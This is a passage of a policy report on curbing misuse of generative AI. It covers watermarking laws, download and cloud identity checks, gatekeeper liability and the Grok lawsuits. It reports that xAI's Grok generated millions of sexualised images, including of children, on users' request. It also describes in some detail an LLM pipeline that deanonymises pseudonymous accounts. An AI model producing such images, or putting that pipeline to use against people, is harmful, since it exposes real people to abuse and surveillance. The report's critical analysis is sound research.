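| California, SB 942 and AB 853 | Large providers mark images, video and audio and offer a free detection tool | 2 August 2026; duties for hosts and large platforms from 1 January 2027 | Hosts may not knowingly offer systems that lack the required marking |
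| China, 2025 labelling measures | Online services add visible labels and hidden metadata; platforms check for them | 1 September 2025 | Apply to online services, including those built on open-weight models |

The EU has the most detailed rules on how to mark content. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission, about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. Fines for breaking the underlying law can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

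Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the code generally calls for two layers of marking, such as a watermark and digitally signed metadata. Ordinary text needs only one, and text under 200 tokens needs none. Providers must offer a detection tool, which the police can use for free. Providers have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, so that an investigator does not have to try each company's tool. The Commission's guidelines exempt some output altogether, including source code and translations, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

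JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reports that an early version of the code suggested that developers of open-weight models train marks into the weights, so that businesses building on a model could comply more easily. The final version softened the requirements for model-level marking. The duty in Article 50 still applies to free and open-source AI systems, according to the law firm William Fry. A company that turns an open-weight model into a public app must therefore mark the app's output.

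The Act also has an exception for purely personal, non-professional use, which the Commission reads narrowly. For example, William Fry says that sharing a deepfake of a local politician to criticise a decision would not count as purely personal. But a person who makes a deepfake to harass a classmate is unlikely to add a label just because the law requires one. That person is also unlikely to obey terms of use that forbid stripping out metadata, which the code requires companies to have, according to IPTC, a news-industry standards body.

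California's SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, applies to providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users in total and are available in the state. It does not cover text. The hidden mark it requires must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, none of which names the user. A provider that licenses its system to another company must require by contract that the company keep the marking function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the company has disabled it. However, revoking a licence does not delete weights that someone has already downloaded.

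AB 853, a 2025 amendment, delayed the law's start from January to August 2026 and extended it to websites that offer models for download. From January 2027, these hosts may not knowingly make available a generative AI system that does not add the required marks. This could encourage developers to build marking into their releases, since most users look for models on the major hosts. The rule cannot affect copies already in circulation. Developers could also comply by including marking software that users can leave out, unless regulators require more durable marking.

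China's rules require services to visibly label much of the content they generate and to record the service's name and a content number in the file's metadata. Social platforms must look for this metadata and label the post accordingly. A user can ask for a version without the visible label, but must first accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must keep a record of the request for at least six months. That record could help police identify a person, but no such record exists when someone runs a model on a home computer.

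None of these laws can make a watermark more informative, because a statute can require a capability but can't change a mathematical limit, as Li and colleagues point out.

### Do marks help if only careless users leave them in?

Watermarks may be useful even if they do not stop a determined expert, because many offenders are careless. Hardly any customers of the booter sites hid their network address, and James Strahler, who harassed women he knew, kept his AI tools on his own phone. People like these may well leave a watermark in place, especially if it is trained into the weights and they do not know about it.

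How far this helps to catch them depends on the weakest step. For a watermark to lead police to a person, the mark must survive, a detector must find it, and some record must link it to a user:

P(identified) = P(mark survives) × P(detected) × P(linked to a user)

A watermark can identify a user only if the offender leaves it intact, a detector finds it, and a record links it to that person. When everyone downloads the same public copy of a model and nobody records who they are, the third step is impossible, however careless the offender or accurate the detector. With an app that keeps customer records, all three steps can be fairly likely. Watermarks are therefore most likely to expose careless offenders who use an app instead of running a model at home. But many of these offenders target someone they know, and the police can often identify them without technical help.

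There is a stronger case for using watermarks to establish that an image is artificial, which even Internet Watch Foundation analysts can find difficult, than to identify who made it. A surviving watermark could help police decide which images to investigate first and spend less time searching for children who do not exist, even if it contains no information about the offender. Police would need to be careful, because a watermarked image may still show a real child whose photograph someone altered with AI, and a missing watermark does not prove that an image is a photograph.

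Marking legitimate content can also help, and it doesn't require offenders to cooperate. Anthropic attaches content credentials, which are signed notes in the metadata, to some of the files Claude produces. They follow an industry standard called C2PA, which makers of cameras and photo-editing software also use. A newspaper can use the same standard to show readers where a picture came from, and readers can check it. This protects only people who look for the signature, and many genuine files will not have one.

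## Would identity checks and better investigation catch more offenders?

A watermark in a public model cannot lead police to a person because nobody records who has a copy. Governments could try to create that record by making people identify themselves before they download a model or rent a computer to run it. They could also help police follow the traces that offenders leave in payments, account data and what they write online.

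### Registering downloads

Hugging Face already lets developers ask for users' details before releasing a model's files, which it calls gating. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, the setting is off unless the developer turns it on, and approval is then automatic unless the developer chooses to review each request. Users must log in and agree to share their username and email address. Developers can add questions about the user's employer, country or intended use, and can download a list of all applicants' names, email addresses and request times.

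The standard process involves no check of identity documents, so a false name and a spare email address are enough. Some developers look more closely. People who want one of Meta's Llama models fill in a form and may wait a few days for approval, according to the company's download instructions, *Hugging Face*.

Even a register of verified names would cover only the people who downloaded the model from that host. Suppose a developer approves 1,000 people, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the file on or having it stolen. The chance that at least one copy escapes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With 10,000 approved users, it is above 99.99 percent. Once a copy escapes, anyone can get the model without registering, as happened within days to Meta's first LLaMA model. Blocking a user on Hugging Face only prevents further downloads. Someone can also upload a modified version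 as a new model, which has no access controls by default.

A register would therefore mostly catch people who gave their real details and did not look for another copy. It would rarely give police a first lead, but it could support other evidence against someone they already suspected. Having to register might also deter a curious teenager, at least if no ungated model did the same job.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a stricter check for a few very capable models. Developers would give these only to researchers with verified credentials, as the biomedical databases dbGaP and UK Biobank do with sensitive health data. Recipients would also have to meet security standards designed to prevent leaks. Limiting access to a small, vetted group makes a leak less likely and easier to trace, but it also means that not everyone can download the model.

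### Customer checks by cloud companies

Some offenders cannot run the model they want on their own computer. A model needs memory roughly equal to its number of parameters multiplied by the size of each one, and users can reduce that size by storing the parameters less precisely.

| Text model | Approximate memory | Where it can run | Would a cloud company have a customer record? |
|---|---|---|---|
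| 8 billion parameters, half a byte each | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop | No |
| 120 billion parameters, half a byte each | 60 GB | A powerful workstation or one data-centre chip | Only if the user rents |
| 671 billion parameters (DeepSeek R1), one byte each | 671 GB | Several data-centre chips | Usually |

Customer checks would miss offenders who make abuse imagery on home computers, but could reach fraud or hacking groups that need the largest text models and have to rent hardware to run them.

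Banks have to verify who their customers are, a practice known as "know your customer". In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a similar duty for American companies that rent out computing power. They would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, including those on free trials. They would also have had to record details including each customer's name, address, phone number, source of payment and network addresses, and keep them for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

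The department had not adopted the rule by March 2025, and by then President Trump had revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. The proposal also exempted American customers. It would not have covered Steven Anderegg, who is accused of making abuse images in Wisconsin, even if he had rented a computer instead of using his own laptop.

A newer American rule, issued in November 2026 by the department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), aims instead to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance,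 or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, whereas a fraudster may need only one. US officials have also made customer checks a condition of some chip-export licences, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

Many proposals for customer checks concern the training of powerful models, which takes far more computing than using them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, proposes requiring identity checks and a declared purpose from customers who use more than a set amount of computing, and argues that linking computing to verified identities deters misuse. To reach ordinary offenders, the threshold would have to be so low that nearly every customer would face a check.

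An offender refused by one company can also try another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that customers can split their work among several providers or countries, and that provider records do not cover privately owned machines. A careful offender could rent through a front company or use a stolen account.

A customer's name also reveals little about what they did. Services that run the model for the customer can record more about how it is used. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that all four AI platforms it examined, including Amazon's and Google's, link requests to customer accounts to varying degrees. Someone who rents a computer and installs a model on it may leave only a bill and a record of connections. Cloud companies could look for unusual patterns of computing, but *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that misuse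 probably wouldn't reliably stand out.

### Better use of existing traces

Payment records can expose people who buy images or access to an app, including some who pay in cryptocurrency. Bitcoin's public ledger shows every transfer between addresses but not who owns the addresses. Investigators follow the coins to an exchange, a business that swaps them for ordinary money, and demand the customer's name. In 2019 the US Department of Justice announced 337 arrests of people who had used Welcome to Video, a site that sold child abuse videos for bitcoin. Offenders can make tracing harder by using cryptocurrencies designed to hide transfers, and someone who runs a free model at home may make no payments to trace.

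Police often know which company has the data they need but cannot get it quickly because it is in another country. Under the traditional procedure, mutual legal assistance, the request goes through both governments, which can take many months. If the company deletes its logs after 90 days, they may be gone before the request arrives.

Newer agreements let police go to the company directly. Since October 2022, British authorities have been able to send orders to American providers, but only for crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The offences of sharing intimate images carried at most two years when Parliament created them in 2023, so they did not qualify. The agreement does cover making child abuse images, which carries up to ten years. A European Union regulation adopted in 2023, which applies from August 2026, allows orders for a user's identifying details in any criminal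 case. Companies normally have ten days to reply, or eight hours in an emergency.

Agreements that speed up access to records would help most where an offender used a real account with a foreign company, as some of Grok's users presumably did, but they can't help if nobody kept the records.

Undercover work can reach people who hide their network address. In 2015 the FBI took over Playpen, a dark-web forum for child abuse material, and ran it for about two weeks, using software that made visitors' computers reveal their real addresses. By 2017 it had reported nearly 900 arrests worldwide. The site had more than 150,000 accounts, so most users probably escaped, even though some people may have had several accounts. Running the forum also meant leaving abuse material available. This method can reach even careful offenders who visit a forum to trade images or get advice, but not those who keep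 to themselves.

Journalists, who have no police powers, have identified some operators. In May 2025 the investigative group Bellingcat, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and two Danish outlets reported that a Canadian hospital pharmacist was a central figure behind MrDeepfakes. They had connected email addresses and data from old breaches. This research works best on someone who has run a site for years and reused an old email address. It takes skilled people a long time, so they tend to investigate operators rather than the thousands of people who use a site.

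### Identifying people from what they write

Language models could make some of that research much cheaper. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts from their posts. The AI used clues that a human investigator could also have used, such as a job, a city, a hobby or a writing habit.

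They measured recall, the share of identifiable people whom the system correctly names, and precision, the share of its answers that are correct. A system can improve its precision by answering only when its confidence is high, but it then names fewer people.

In one experiment, researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each person's posts and access to the web. The agent named 226 people correctly (67 percent) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for the other 87. When it did give a name, it was right 90 percent of the time. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

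To test larger numbers, Lermen and colleagues built a four-stage system. A language model first summarises the revealing details in each account. The system then converts the summaries into lists of numbers and finds the accounts whose lists are most similar. A stronger model compares the best candidates, and a final step estimates how likely the chosen match is to be correct. The table shows how many people the system found when the researchers required 99 percent precision. The older method is adapted from one that researchers used to identify Netflix customers from their film ratings.

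| Test | People to identify | Accounts searched | Recall with AI | Recall with older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles matched to Hacker News accounts | 987 | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit users matched across film communities | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit users matched to their own posts from before or after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | About one third | Near 0% |

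People who wrote more were much easier to find. In the film test, recall at 90 percent precision was 3.1 percent for users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48.1 percent for those who had mentioned at least ten. The number of candidates mattered less. In the Hacker News test, increasing the pool from 1,000 accounts to 89,000 reduced recall at the same precision from 68 to 55 percent, and the researchers extrapolate to about 45 percent for a million accounts.

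*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI agents outperform older methods. In the hardest version of the Netflix test, the agents identified 79.2 percent of people, while a classical method identified 56.0 percent.

These results probably overstate what police could achieve against offenders. People who link to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide, and the posts on either side of a one-year gap came from the same account. Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on interviews with 33 scientists about their work, after the publisher had partly redacted the transcripts. It identified nine scientists correctly and two incorrectly, as far as the researchers could tell from checking by hand.

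Most of the tests also guaranteed that the right person was somewhere in the pool. Police would often not know this, and precision then depends on π, the share of accounts that have a true match:

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

TPR is recall. FMR is how often the system picks the wrong person when the right one is among the candidates, and FPIR is how often it names someone when the right person is not among them. Lermen and colleagues calculate that even if only one account in 10,000 has a match, the system could find about 9 percent of those people, with 90 percent of its identifications correct.

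That estimate is fragile. With π at 0.0001 and recall at 0.09, 90 percent precision requires an FPIR of about one in a million, but the researchers tested only 5,000 accounts that had no match. A single false match among them would have lowered the estimated precision to about 4 percent. A wide search could therefore name many innocent people, just as checking a text against a million marked copies of a model would.

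The method is most promising against people who post a lot, such as forum administrators or members who teach others how to remove a model's safeguards. Some may be careful about their network address but still mention their job or town. A person who generates images at home and writes nothing online gives the system nothing to compare. Offenders who learn about the method can post less, change accounts or invent details.

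### When a higher average misses the worst offenders

All these measures tend to work better on careless offenders, so the overall chance of being caught can rise without affecting the people who do the most harm. Suppose 900 careless offenders each have a 5 percent chance of being caught and 100 careful ones each have a 0.1 percent chance. Police can expect to catch about 45 people, or 4.5 percent. If better investigation doubles the risk for the careless group, the average rises to 9 percent while the careful group's risk stays the same. If each careful offender commits 50 offences and each careless one commits one, the careful group commits about 85 percent of all offences.

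The average detection rate can also fall when a measure succeeds. If the higher risk persuades 800 of the careless offenders to stop, the average for those who remain is about 5 percent. Police statistics would show a lower detection rate despite 80 percent fewer offenders. But a rise from 5 to 10 percent may not persuade many people, because it is still well below the threshold that Loughran and colleagues found.

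### Privacy, speech and access

An identity check applies to everyone who wants the model or computer, and nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. The think tank ITIF argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the American proposal would create new privacy risks for cloud customers, put American companies at a disadvantage and still fail to stop malicious users. Stored identity documents are also valuable to thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs.

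The danger is greater for people whose government may want to find them. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026) argues that activists rely on these models to resist authoritarian rule. A dissident who runs a model at home does not have to trust a company with politically dangerous questions, but a download register could show the authorities who downloaded it. AI-assisted identification creates a similar problem even without a register. Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could use it against journalists and activists, and stalkers could use it to find victims. They doubt that AI companies can prevent this, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching.

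Researchers may lose access too. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, a user who says they are affiliated with China's Harbin Institute of Technology asks Meta to reverse its refusal to grant access, saying the model is for academic work on robots. The post does not give Meta's reason, though the university has been on a US trade blacklist since 2020. This single case does not show how often researchers are refused.

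In the United States, a mandatory licence might also conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, call customer identification an important step despite its limitations. They advise the United States to delay the Department of Commerce's separate proposed rules on monitoring AI models until its allies adopt similar ones. The department's proposal tried to limit the privacy risk of identity checks by requiring companies to protect customer records, for example with encryption, and to restrict which employees could see them. It also offered exemptions to companies with programmes to detect and deter abuse. The Institute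 for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes work on such programmes, including a version that several companies could run together.

Abuse programmes let a company focus on suspicious activity instead of collecting documents from every customer, but they require it to monitor what customers do. Identity checks are easier to justify for customers renting large amounts of computing power, because there are fewer of them and the potential harm is greater. For a model that runs on a laptop, identity checks would put millions of lawful users' details at risk, and offenders could avoid the checks by copying the model from someone else.

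## Who can be held responsible when the user cannot be found?

An offender who copies a model from a friend can avoid an identity check, but may still rely on a business that is easy to find. Meta carried the messages that Steven Anderegg allegedly sent, and PayPal had a record of a customer who paid the Danish operator. Lawmakers can place duties on intermediaries like these, or on whoever supplied the tool. Legal scholars use the term "gatekeeper liability" for holding an intermediary or supplier legally responsible when it could have prevented another person's wrong.

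### Four conditions for gatekeeper liability

The American legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out the theory in *Gatekeepers* (1986). A typical gatekeeper is an accountant who can stop a fraudulent share sale by refusing to approve the company's books. Kraakman argued that the law should penalise a gatekeeper only when ordinary penalties have failed to deter the offenders and the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in. The gatekeeper must also be able to detect the wrong at reasonable cost and prevent it reliably, even if offenders look for a more willing gatekeeper.

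Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner applied similar reasoning to computer viruses in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (2006). People who release viruses are often anonymous, abroad or too poor to pay for the damage. Their internet provider is easy to find and can cut off an infected computer, so Lichtman and Posner argued that it should bear some liability. They acknowledged that a provider liable for its customers' wrongs may turn away harmless customers who bring in little money.

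Liability also deters little if the responsible party cannot pay damages. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), named after the legal term for someone who cannot pay what a court orders. Suppose a company could spend $20,000 on a filter that lowers its chance of causing a $1 million loss from 10 to 5 percent. The filter is worth buying because it prevents $50,000 of expected harm. A company with several million dollars would buy it to avoid paying damages. A company with only $100,000 cannot lose more than that, so the filter lowers its expected loss by only $5,000 and it would not buy one.

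Together these arguments suggest a test. Liability is most likely to reduce misuse when:

1. a regulator or victim can find the party;
2. the party can pay;
3. it can detect or prevent the harm at reasonable cost;
4. it will not respond by blocking much lawful activity.

The table applies the test to four kinds of party.

| Party | Can be found? | Can pay? | Can prevent the harm cheaply? | Lawful activity at risk |
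|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large social platform | Yes | Yes | Yes, once someone reports an image | Some, if it removes whatever anyone reports |
| Nudify service | Often not | Varies | Yes, by refusing requests | Little for a dedicated app, more for a general image generator |
| Model host | Usually | Varies | Yes for models plainly made for abuse | Little for those models, much for general ones |
| Original developer | Usually | Varies | Mainly before release | Potentially a great deal |

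### Social platforms

Large platforms meet the first three conditions, but American law has long protected them. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that this protects a service even if it knows about a harmful post and leaves it up. The protection does not cover federal crimes or content that the service helped to create.

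The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gave platforms a removal duty and made it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. An AI-generated image counts if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one. If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that publishing it caused harm or was intended to, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. If it shows a child, they must prove an intent to humiliate or harass the child, or to gratify someone's sexual desire. The maximum sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of children. Threatening to publish an AI-generated image carries up to 18 months if it shows an adult and 30 months if it shows a child.

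This law makes it a crime to publish such an image, so a person who makes one and shows it to no one does not break it.

The removal duty does not depend on finding the offender. A platform must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The duty covers public websites and apps that mainly carry their users' content, but not email or broadband providers. It can limit the harm from an image whatever model produced it, but the victim has to know that the image exists and where it is.

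The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has enforced the removal duty since 19 May 2026. Before then, its chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit and X (FTC, 2026). The agency can seek civil penalties, which were $53,088 per violation in 2025. In September, it again asked victims to report platforms that had not acted within 48 hours (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

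The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) also gives online services limited immunity. A service that stores users' content is not liable for illegal material unless it knows about it and fails to act promptly, and governments may not require it to monitor everything. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, or face fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, the European Commission opened a DSA investigation into X, arguing that the company may not have properly assessed the risks of Grok's image features before launching them in Europe. Irish and British data-protection authorities are separately investigating whether the use of people's photographs was lawful.

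Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and remove it once they know about it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Criminal law in England and Wales also goes further than the American Act. It bans sharing an intimate image without consent, creating a fake one of an adult, and asking someone else to create one. It also bans possessing a realistic AI-generated image of child abuse, even at home. In three American states, the Anderegg ruling prevents prosecutors from charging people for possessing such images at home.

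### False reports and excessive removal

A platform that removes everything people report will also remove lawful images. A removal request under the Take It Down Act must include a signature, contact details, the location of the image and a short statement that the requester believes in good faith that it is non-consensual. The Act sets no specific penalty for a false request and gives the uploader no right to respond. It also protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

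Platforms therefore have a much stronger incentive to remove posts than to keep them. Suppose a post earns a platform ten cents in advertising, and the penalty for wrongly keeping it is $53,000. If the FTC pursued every failure, the platform would do better to remove the post whenever the chance that the request was valid exceeded one in 530,000. If the FTC pursued only one failure in a thousand, that threshold would still be just one in 530.

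American copyright law offers some evidence of what can happen when platforms may be held liable for their users' violations. Under a 1998 law, platforms avoid this liability by removing material when they receive a notice. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a large sample of these notices, mostly sent by automated systems, in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). About three in ten were of doubtful validity, and roughly one in 25 targeted material that plainly was not the copyrighted work named in the notice. This happened even though the law lets uploaders contest a removal and makes people who knowingly send false notices liable for damages.

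Supporters of fast removal reply that intimate images differ from copyrighted material. Moderators can usually see whether an image is sexual, but they may not recognise a copyrighted song. An image left up can also spread to many other sites within days, whereas a platform can restore a lawful image it removed by mistake. These are good reasons for a short deadline, but they do not fully answer the objection. A moderator cannot tell from an image whether the person in it consented, so a rival could use false reports to get an adult performer's images removed, and the platform would have no duty to restore them.

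Legislators could reduce the problem without extending the 48-hour deadline. Under the DSA, platforms must tell uploaders why they removed something and offer a way to appeal. They must also stop processing notices, after a warning, from people who frequently send clearly unfounded ones. If American law included a similar appeal, platforms could still remove the image first.

### Nudify services

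The operator of a nudify app can prevent misuse more easily than anyone else, because it runs the model and receives every request. But operators can be hard to find. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudify sites in 2024 but could not name all of them. One of the named operators, the American company Briver, agreed in 2025 to pay $100,000.

In May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 12 nudify sites under the Take It Down Act, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). The Act covers sites whose regular business includes making non-consensual intimate images available, but its removal duty applies to images published on the site. If an app sends the image only to the customer who ordered it, the victim has no published image to ask the app to remove.

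Some states have therefore begun to regulate the tools themselves. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website or program from letting people access, download or use it to create a realistic image that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original image did not. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Victims can also sue for up to three times their losses, even if no one shared the image.

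That right would matter to a nanny described in The Markup's *California investigates Elon Musk’s AI company after ‘avalanche’ of complaints*. She says she found AI-generated sexual images of herself on the iPad of a man whose children she looked after. California's deepfake law allows prosecutors to pursue companies that "recklessly aid and abet" the distribution of such images, but her lawyer, Sam Dordulian, says it does not help her because the man apparently had not distributed them. She has to rely on older laws on negligence and emotional distress. Under a law like Minnesota's, she could sue the tool's operator if she found out which tool the man had used.

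Minnesota's law exempts tools that need "technical skill", which it defines as substantial individual skill and judgment in shaping the output. Installing an open-weight image generator, adding components to it and adjusting the settings could plausibly meet that definition, so the exemption may protect the model's developer. It is unlikely to protect someone who packages the same model into an app with one button.

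### The EU ban and open-weight models

On 2 December 2026 the EU began applying a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban, an amendment to the AI Act, carries fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

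A provider, meaning a company or person that puts an AI system on the market, breaks the rule if the system's purpose is to make such material. The provider of a general image generator also breaks it if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material with it "without significant technical modification", according to *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026). Businesses that use someone else's system break the rule only if they use it to make such material, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

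Three features of the law determine how far it reaches open-weight models:

- **The open-source exemption does not apply.** The AI Act leaves out many free and open-source systems, but not those that fall under its list of banned practices, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*.
- **The ban covers systems, not models.** The Act treats a model as one component of a system, which also needs something like a user interface. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, concludes that someone who modifies a model and offers a finished nudify tool can be covered, but that it is not clear whether distributing the weights alone is.
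- **Modification by the user matters.** A court might call the components that Anderegg allegedly added to Stable Diffusion a significant technical modification, which would put the resulting images outside the original developer's responsibility. It might decide otherwise if such an add-on took two clicks to install.

The European Commission is consulting until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines for the ban, as Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports. The guidelines could settle some of these questions.

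Alexandersson also reads the ban as applying to private individuals who use such tools. That is doubtful because the Act has an exception for purely personal use, so someone who makes images alone at home may be subject only to national criminal law. The ban mainly affects providers, which are easier to find.

### The lawsuits over Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok is a closed model, so its operator is known, has money and can see what users request. In nine days around New Year 2026 it posted more than 4.4 million images on X, up from about 312,000 in the nine days before. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that at least 41 percent were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000, which implies more than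 23,000 in total. On 8 January X limited the feature to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. X later blocked requests to show real people in revealing clothing, though Grok's own app and website still allowed users to make sexual content in private. At least on X, then, the company could prevent much of the harm quickly.

Victims have sued, including five children who brought a class action in California, two families in Arkansas, and a British member of parliament who sued over fake images of herself. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026) lists these cases and reports that xAI's parent company, SpaceX, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for these and other claims.

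One claim in the class action concerns an offender whom police did find. According to IBTimes UK's *Man Dies by Suicide After Using Grok AI* (2026), the complaint alleges that a man used Grok over several months to make about 7,000 abuse images of his 11-year-old stepdaughter from a single photograph. He died after his arrest, so the girl's best chance of compensation may be from xAI, which the complaint also accuses of reporting the abuse inadequately.

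Section 230 may not protect xAI, because Grok produced the images. The company could argue that its users supplied the photographs and instructions, and the US Supreme Court has not decided who counts as the creator of AI output. Section 230 matters less when someone runs an open-weight model on a home computer, because the developer is not providing an online service.

xAI has also sued offenders. In July 2026 it filed a case against a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026) reports in *xAI Sues Grok User For Generating Nonconsensual Sexualized Deepfakes*. The developer of an open-weight model usually would not know whom to sue. Such a lawsuit may frighten other users, but an individual is unlikely to have enough money to pay for the harm.

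The company says it has suspended more than 50,000 accounts and sent over 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, leading to 244 arrests, according to News From The States. That is about one arrest for every 290 reports. The share of offenders eventually arrested could be much higher, because some reports may concern the same person and some investigations are presumably still open. Even so, a report from a provider does not always make an arrest likely.

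xAI has meanwhile challenged Minnesota's law, arguing that it restricts free speech. The law has no exception for people who consent, and xAI says that its definition of an intimate part could cover a picture of shirtless men. Its example is an AI-generated image, posted by President Trump, of himself and members of his cabinet in swimwear. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026), Masnick, a critic of both Grok and nudify apps, agrees that the law is far too broad.

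Minnesota replies that the law regulates what a tool can do, not what anyone says. It adds that the Constitution does not protect child abuse images or obscene material, and that the law's realism requirement excludes parody. A district judge refused to block the law in September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court put the law on hold on 2 October while the case continues. The objection about consent is weaker against the EU rule, which applies only where the person shown has not explicitly agreed.

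### Model hosts

Hosts such as Hugging Face can remove models made for abuse, and can often recognise them because uploaders have to describe a model if they want others to find it, and many post sample images. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell counted almost 35,000 downloadable models designed to imitate particular real people, nearly all of them women. Users had downloaded them close to 15 million times. Removing such models does not affect people who want a general image generator for advertising or art. Holding hosts liable for everything people do with a general model would be far more damaging, because a host cannot tell which downloaders will misuse it.

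American law currently puts little pressure on hosts. Section 230 arguably protects them because someone else supplied the model. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images, but not model weights, even those made only to produce such images. As worded, Minnesota's law could reach hosts, since it covers anyone whose website lets people download a nudification program. But that law is on hold, exempts tools that need technical skill, and leaves section 230 intact.

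In the EU, a host that learns it is storing illegal content must act promptly to keep its immunity under the Digital Services Act. If an add-on made to undress people in photos counts as illegal content, a single well-founded complaint could therefore oblige a host to remove it. That depends partly on how the Commission and the courts treat model weights that come without a finished app.

Britain has targeted tools for making child abuse imagery more directly. The crime and policing legislation that the government introduced in February 2025 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply them, with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition covers programs and other electronic information made or adapted for creating abuse images, which can include a fine-tuned model or an add-on file. It does not cover a general model merely because someone could misuse it.

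This offence applies both to people who upload a specialised model and to people who keep one at home. Police who search a device could charge its owner over the model even if they find no images, but the offence does little to help them find a suspect.

### Original developers

Victims could also sue the company that trained the model. In American law the most likely claim is negligence, which requires proof that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. A party is careless if

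B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose misuse of a model will cause $5 million of harm, and a precaution costing $200,000 would prevent a tenth of it. The precaution avoids $500,000 of harm, so a developer that leaves it out is careless by this standard.

Supporters of liability say that developers can foresee the misuse, since the Internet Watch Foundation has documented it for years. Some precautions, such as removing abuse images from the training data, cost little compared with training a model. The developer is also the last party able to act before the weights spread beyond anyone's control. Without liability, it can release the weights and leave victims to bear the resulting harm.

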